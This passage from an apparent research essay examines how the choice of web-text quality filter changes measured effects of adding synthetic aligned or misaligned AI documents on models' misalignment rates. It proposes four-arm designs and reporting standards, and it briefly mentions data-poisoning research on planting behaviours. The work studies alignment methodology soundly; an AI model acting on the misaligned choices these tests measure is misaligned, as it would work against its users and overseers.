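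Its results still show that differences between corpora can depend on model size. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller base model trained on RefinedWeb had a correlation of 0.68 between confidence and performance, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on DCLM and −0.12 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. At 1 billion parameters, the DCLM model had a correlation of 0.01 and the FineWeb-Edu model −0.10, and the RefinedWeb model no longer had the highest. An experimenter who tested only the smaller models would conclude that educational filtering badly damages a model's sense of what it knows.

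The missing experiment could use the design in *Edu-QuRating*, where models with 1 billion parameters train on 45 billion tokens and only the selection of web text varies. Each run takes about two days on eight H100s. The tests cover teaching knowledge, science, common sense and reading, and adding a few thousand scenarios about AI would take very little compute compared with training.

Models this small might not show an effect even if the filter has one. Minder and colleagues first tried their method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. At that size, all their versions scored about the same on the AI dilemmas, and the method reduced risky choices by only about 2 points. The reduction reached 18 points in the larger model, which was trained on five times as much text. A null result from comparing FineWeb-Edu with DCLM would probably not mean much unless the models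 were at least as large as that one.

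## How the choice of baseline can change a measured effect

Each experiment testing whether training text shapes a model's dispositions has kept one quality filter and changed something else. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to DCLM, the misalignment rate fell by about 36 points. The same documents might have lowered it by 20 or 40 points in a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, but an experiment on DCLM alone can't show how much.

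### The interaction and the four-arm design

Let Y(q, d) be a model's score on a test of disposition, such as its misalignment rate. Here q is the quality filter that selected its web text, and d is 1 if the researchers changed the data and 0 if they didn't. A study that uses only filter A estimates

effect under A = Y(A, 1) − Y(A, 0)

The interaction is the difference between this effect and the effect of the same change under another filter, B:

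interaction = [Y(B, 1) − Y(B, 0)] − [Y(A, 1) − Y(A, 0)]

If the interaction is zero, the choice of baseline didn't change the measured effect, even if the two filters produce models with very different scores. Estimating the interaction takes four models, one for each combination of filter and change. They should have the same pool of web pages, number of tokens, added documents, post-training and test.

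No published study seems to have done this with two quality filters and a test of disposition. Tice and colleagues' models include a set with the same structure, in which the second filter is their blocklist for text about AI. These are the base models' misalignment rates on the article questions:

| Web text | No added documents | Aligned documents added | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 44.7% | 9.2% | −35.5 |
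| DCLM after the blocklist | 30.9% | 4.2% | −26.7 |

The documents lowered the rate by 8.8 points less after the blocklist. This difference, called the interaction, is 16 points on the textbook questions. After post-training, with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, it is about 4 points on the article questions.

Some interaction was unavoidable because a rate that starts at 30.9% can't fall by 35.5 points. In proportional terms, the result on the article questions reverses. The documents cut misaligned choices by 79% with ordinary DCLM and by 86% after the blocklist. Researchers should publish all four scores so readers can compare them on either scale.

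A filter's measured effect still depends on the baseline when it is expressed in terms of compute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) divides the compute a baseline model would need to reach the filtered model's loss by the compute used to train the filtered model. If a different baseline corpus let the baseline model reach that loss with less compute, the ratio for the same filtered model would be lower.

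Interactions are also harder to measure than simple effects, because they combine the chance variation of four training runs instead of two. Matching the precision of a two-model comparison takes twice as many runs of each model, or four times as many in total. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so their 8.8-point result could be partly chance.

At Tice and colleagues' cost of about $35,000 a run, training four models separately would cost about $140,000. A team could instead pretrain one model on each filter's text, then take each through midtraining with and without the added documents. At the same run lengths, this would reduce the total training from 2,200 billion tokens to 1,200 billion. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a related method, which reruns part of pretraining from a saved checkpoint with altered data. That works for changing whether the documents are added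 (d), but it can't properly change the filter (q), because a checkpoint trained on DCLM has already learned from DCLM.

### The dose depends on the filter

In the DCLM experiment, the pretraining data contained 500 billion tokens of web text and 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents. The blocklist flagged 46.5 billion of the web tokens, so there was about one synthetic token for every nine flagged ones. Since many flagged pages aren't about AI, the synthetic documents probably made up a larger share of the AI text than that ratio suggests. If only a fifth of the flagged text was about AI, there was about one synthetic token for every two web tokens about AI.

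Suppose another filter left a third as much text about AI. This is hypothetical, because nobody has published a comparable count for a second filter. The same 5 billion tokens would then be added to 15.5 billion flagged tokens, a ratio of about 1 to 3, and would make up 24% of the combined total instead of 10%.

The effect could grow, because the documents would have less existing text to outweigh. Results from the models trained on the documents only at the very end of training offer some support for this. Half of their final billion tokens were synthetic, and the blocklist would flag only about 40 million of the rest, a ratio of about 13 to 1. The base model's misalignment rate fell to 0.9%, compared with 9.2% when the documents were spread throughout training. But the documents were also among the last text the model was trained on, which could explain the difference equally well.

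The effect could instead shrink. A model trained on less text about AI may start with a lower misalignment rate, as the Filtered model did, and have less room to improve. It may also have learned too little about AI to generalize from the documents to new situations.

The effect could also stay the same if it depends on the number of documents about each situation rather than their share of the AI text. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 aligned documents per article question, and that number wouldn't change with the filter. They also cite data-poisoning research in which attackers needed a nearly constant number of documents to plant a behaviour.

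The effect may not change smoothly with the dose either. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports thresholds in both the mixing ratio and model size, so tripling a relative dose could have almost no effect or a large one. A filter could also replace stories with research papers while leaving the amount of AI text the same, and the relative dose wouldn't reflect that change.

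### How far the filters move the training text

Adding 1% of synthetic text is a small change compared with discarding most of the web pool. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity on about a billion tokens held out from their pool, which had been cleaned with rules and deduplication but not filtered by a quality classifier. Perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on random pages from the pool, 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, and 14.0 for the one trained on DCLM's. On a geometric average, the FineWeb-Edu model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability than the random-page model did, and the DCLM model gave it about 14% less.

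These figures also give a rough distance between each selection and the pool. A model's average loss is the natural logarithm of its perplexity. Nait Saada and colleagues use the fact that, for an ideal model, this loss has two parts:

loss on the pool = entropy of the pool + KL(pool ‖ training text)

The entropy is how unpredictable the pool is in itself, so it is the same for every model. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the training text represents the pool. Subtracting the first model's loss cancels the entropy and leaves an estimate of the divergence per token:

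FineWeb-Edu: ln 14.7 − ln 12.1 ≈ 0.19

DCLM: ln 14.0 − ln 12.1 ≈ 0.15

The same calculation gives only 0.06 and 0.03 for random pages chosen to match each selection's mix of topics and formats. A team that adjusted DCLM to match the pool's topics and formats would therefore still have a baseline quite unlike the pool.

The models were small and far from ideal, so the distances are approximate. They also don't show direction, so two corpora can be equally far from the pool but very different from each other. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) ran both classifiers on a 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl. At least one classifier rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both gave that rating to only 10.1% of them. Calling either corpus "the standard filtered baseline" therefore hides how much the choice between them changes the baseline.

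### Replacement text

Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged pages with repeats of other DCLM pages, so their experiment measured the effect of swapping 46.5 billion flagged tokens for the same amount of typical DCLM text, which includes many blogs and forum pages. With the same procedure on FineWeb-Edu, the replacement text would include more science and reference articles. The measured difference could therefore change even if removing the AI text had the same effect in both corpora.

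Minder and colleagues avoided this problem when they filtered out harmful documents for a comparison model. They left those documents in the training batches but excluded them from the loss, so the model never learned to predict them and saw everything else in the original order. The drawback is that the model learned from 5.5% fewer tokens. With Tice and colleagues' blocklist, the reduction would be 9.3%.

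Repetition can also differ between corpora. Su and colleagues estimate that, after removing near-duplicates, FineWeb-Edu has only 0.2 trillion distinct tokens and DCLM has 1 trillion. Training on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu would therefore repeat each distinct passage at least 2.5 times on average, while training on as many tokens of deduplicated DCLM wouldn't require any repetition. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) studies the same trade-off between repeating a strictly filtered corpus and using a larger one of lower quality. A four-arm study would need to match repetition across its filters. Otherwise, researchers might mistake an effect of repetition for an effect of the filter.

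### A baseline tuned to benchmarks

The same addition may lower the scores of a corpus tuned to benchmarks but raise those of a less optimised one. This happened when the DCLM team mixed in Wikipedia, books and other curated text.

This affects estimates of how much an alignment method reduces capability. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents lowered the finished model's scores by two to four points on average. But adding misaligned documents throughout training lowered them by three, and each kind lowered the PIQA score by 11 or 12 points when added throughout. So the drop probably has little to do with whether the AIs in the documents behave well. It might be smaller with a baseline that nobody had tuned to these tests, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of it.

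### Changes in how a model reads the test

A filter can also change how a model handles a test's format, apart from any change in the model's dispositions. Wettig and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from their averages because its results were unreliable. The model trained on DCLM's selection scored 54.4% on BoolQ, below the 63.8% scored by the model trained on random pages, although the DCLM model did better on most other tests.

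Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on text selected by different classifiers. On Social IQa, which has three options per question, the model trained on text selected by DCLM's classifier scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 45.8%. But a similar model trained on the released DCLM corpus scored 45.6%, so DCLM's classifier probably doesn't remove what a model needs to understand social situations. A problem with the answer format seems more likely.

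The scenarios about AI have two options, like BoolQ, and address the model as "you". A model trained on a lot of fiction might treat such a scenario as the start of a story where the AI does something dramatic. One trained on school material might treat it as an exam question and pick the answer a teacher would want. The two models could then get different misalignment rates even if they behave the same way in real use. No one has tested this, but researchers could do so by adding matching scenarios about a human employee. If changing the filter altered the answers to both versions equally, the cause would probably not be what the model had read about AI.

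### The case for a standard filtered baseline

A familiar corpus lets researchers compare results and reuse one another's models, as Tice and colleagues did with their DCLM checkpoint.

Filtered text also suits models of the size most researchers can afford to train. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests different cutoffs for BETR, which ranks pages by similarity to benchmark questions. Keeping the top 3% worked best for training runs below 10²¹ operations, the top 10% at around 10²², and the top 30% beyond 10²³. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Tice and colleagues' base models each took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. If this result carries over to a different classifier and pool, DCLM's 10% cutoff is about right at that scale.

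A weaker corpus could create a false interaction. If a model trained on lightly filtered text understood fewer of the scenarios, it would guess more often, and its misalignment rate would move towards 50% regardless of its dispositions. Adding documents might then seem to have less effect.

A team that can afford to train only two more models might learn more by varying the post-training than the quality filter. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reviews studies with mixed results on whether the effects of added documents survive later training. In one of them, the effects tended to disappear during reasoning post-training.

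### The case for adding a lightly filtered arm

The best argument for a lightly filtered arm is that some conclusions depend on it. A single filtered baseline is enough for a first answer on whether aligned documents work better than misaligned ones. But to learn what "natural levels" of writing about AI do to a model, researchers need a corpus from which a classifier hasn't removed nine-tenths of the text.

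A strictly filtered corpus is no longer clearly the baseline closest to real training. Su and colleagues argue that long training runs need more distinct text than DCLM or FineWeb-Edu can supply. They sorted their corpus into five quality levels instead of discarding everything below a single cutoff, and kept 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of web text. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, almost half of them from this corpus. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

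In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further and argue that, with enough compute, not filtering works best. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave the best, even though the models were tested on how well they predicted cleaner text, including FineWeb-Edu.

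That result has little bearing on experiments of today's size. DCLM's full pipeline kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. Tice and colleagues had far more DCLM text than they needed. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool could overtake rule-based filtering at 10³⁰ operations, more than 40 million times the compute used for one of Tice and colleagues' base models. Their work is therefore a poor reason to abandon filtered baselines now, though it does suggest that discarded text may have value.

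On balance, a filtered corpus is a sensible main baseline, and a lightly filtered arm is worth adding when the conclusion is about web text in general. That arm should still use rules to remove spam and garbled pages. Researchers could also test more than two levels of filtering. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) represents different filtering decisions by mixing higher- and lower-scoring parts of a web collection in six proportions. The same method could show whether an effect changes steadily as the filter gets stricter.

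### What a small study should report

A team that can afford only one baseline can still give readers the information they need to judge how far its result might carry over. Most of this requires scoring or reading a sample of pages, which costs very little compared with training:

- **The corpus:** its exact version and crawl dates, the text extractor, any blocked sites, the classifier and cutoff, and the share of text that the classifier kept.
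- **The mix:** the shares of topics and formats in a random sample, before and after filtering if the original pool is available.
- **Text about AI:** its share of the corpus and its main genres, with a hand check of a few hundred flagged pages to estimate how many are really about AI.
- **The dose:** the amount of added text as a share of all training tokens and as a ratio to the existing text about AI.
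- **Replacements and repeats:** what filled the gap left by any removed text, and how often the model read the same pages.
- **Distance from the web:** the baseline model's perplexity on a public sample of unfiltered pages, along with that of a comparable model trained on such pages, if one exists.
- **The scores:** the result for every model before and after the change, including on scenarios that don't involve AI.
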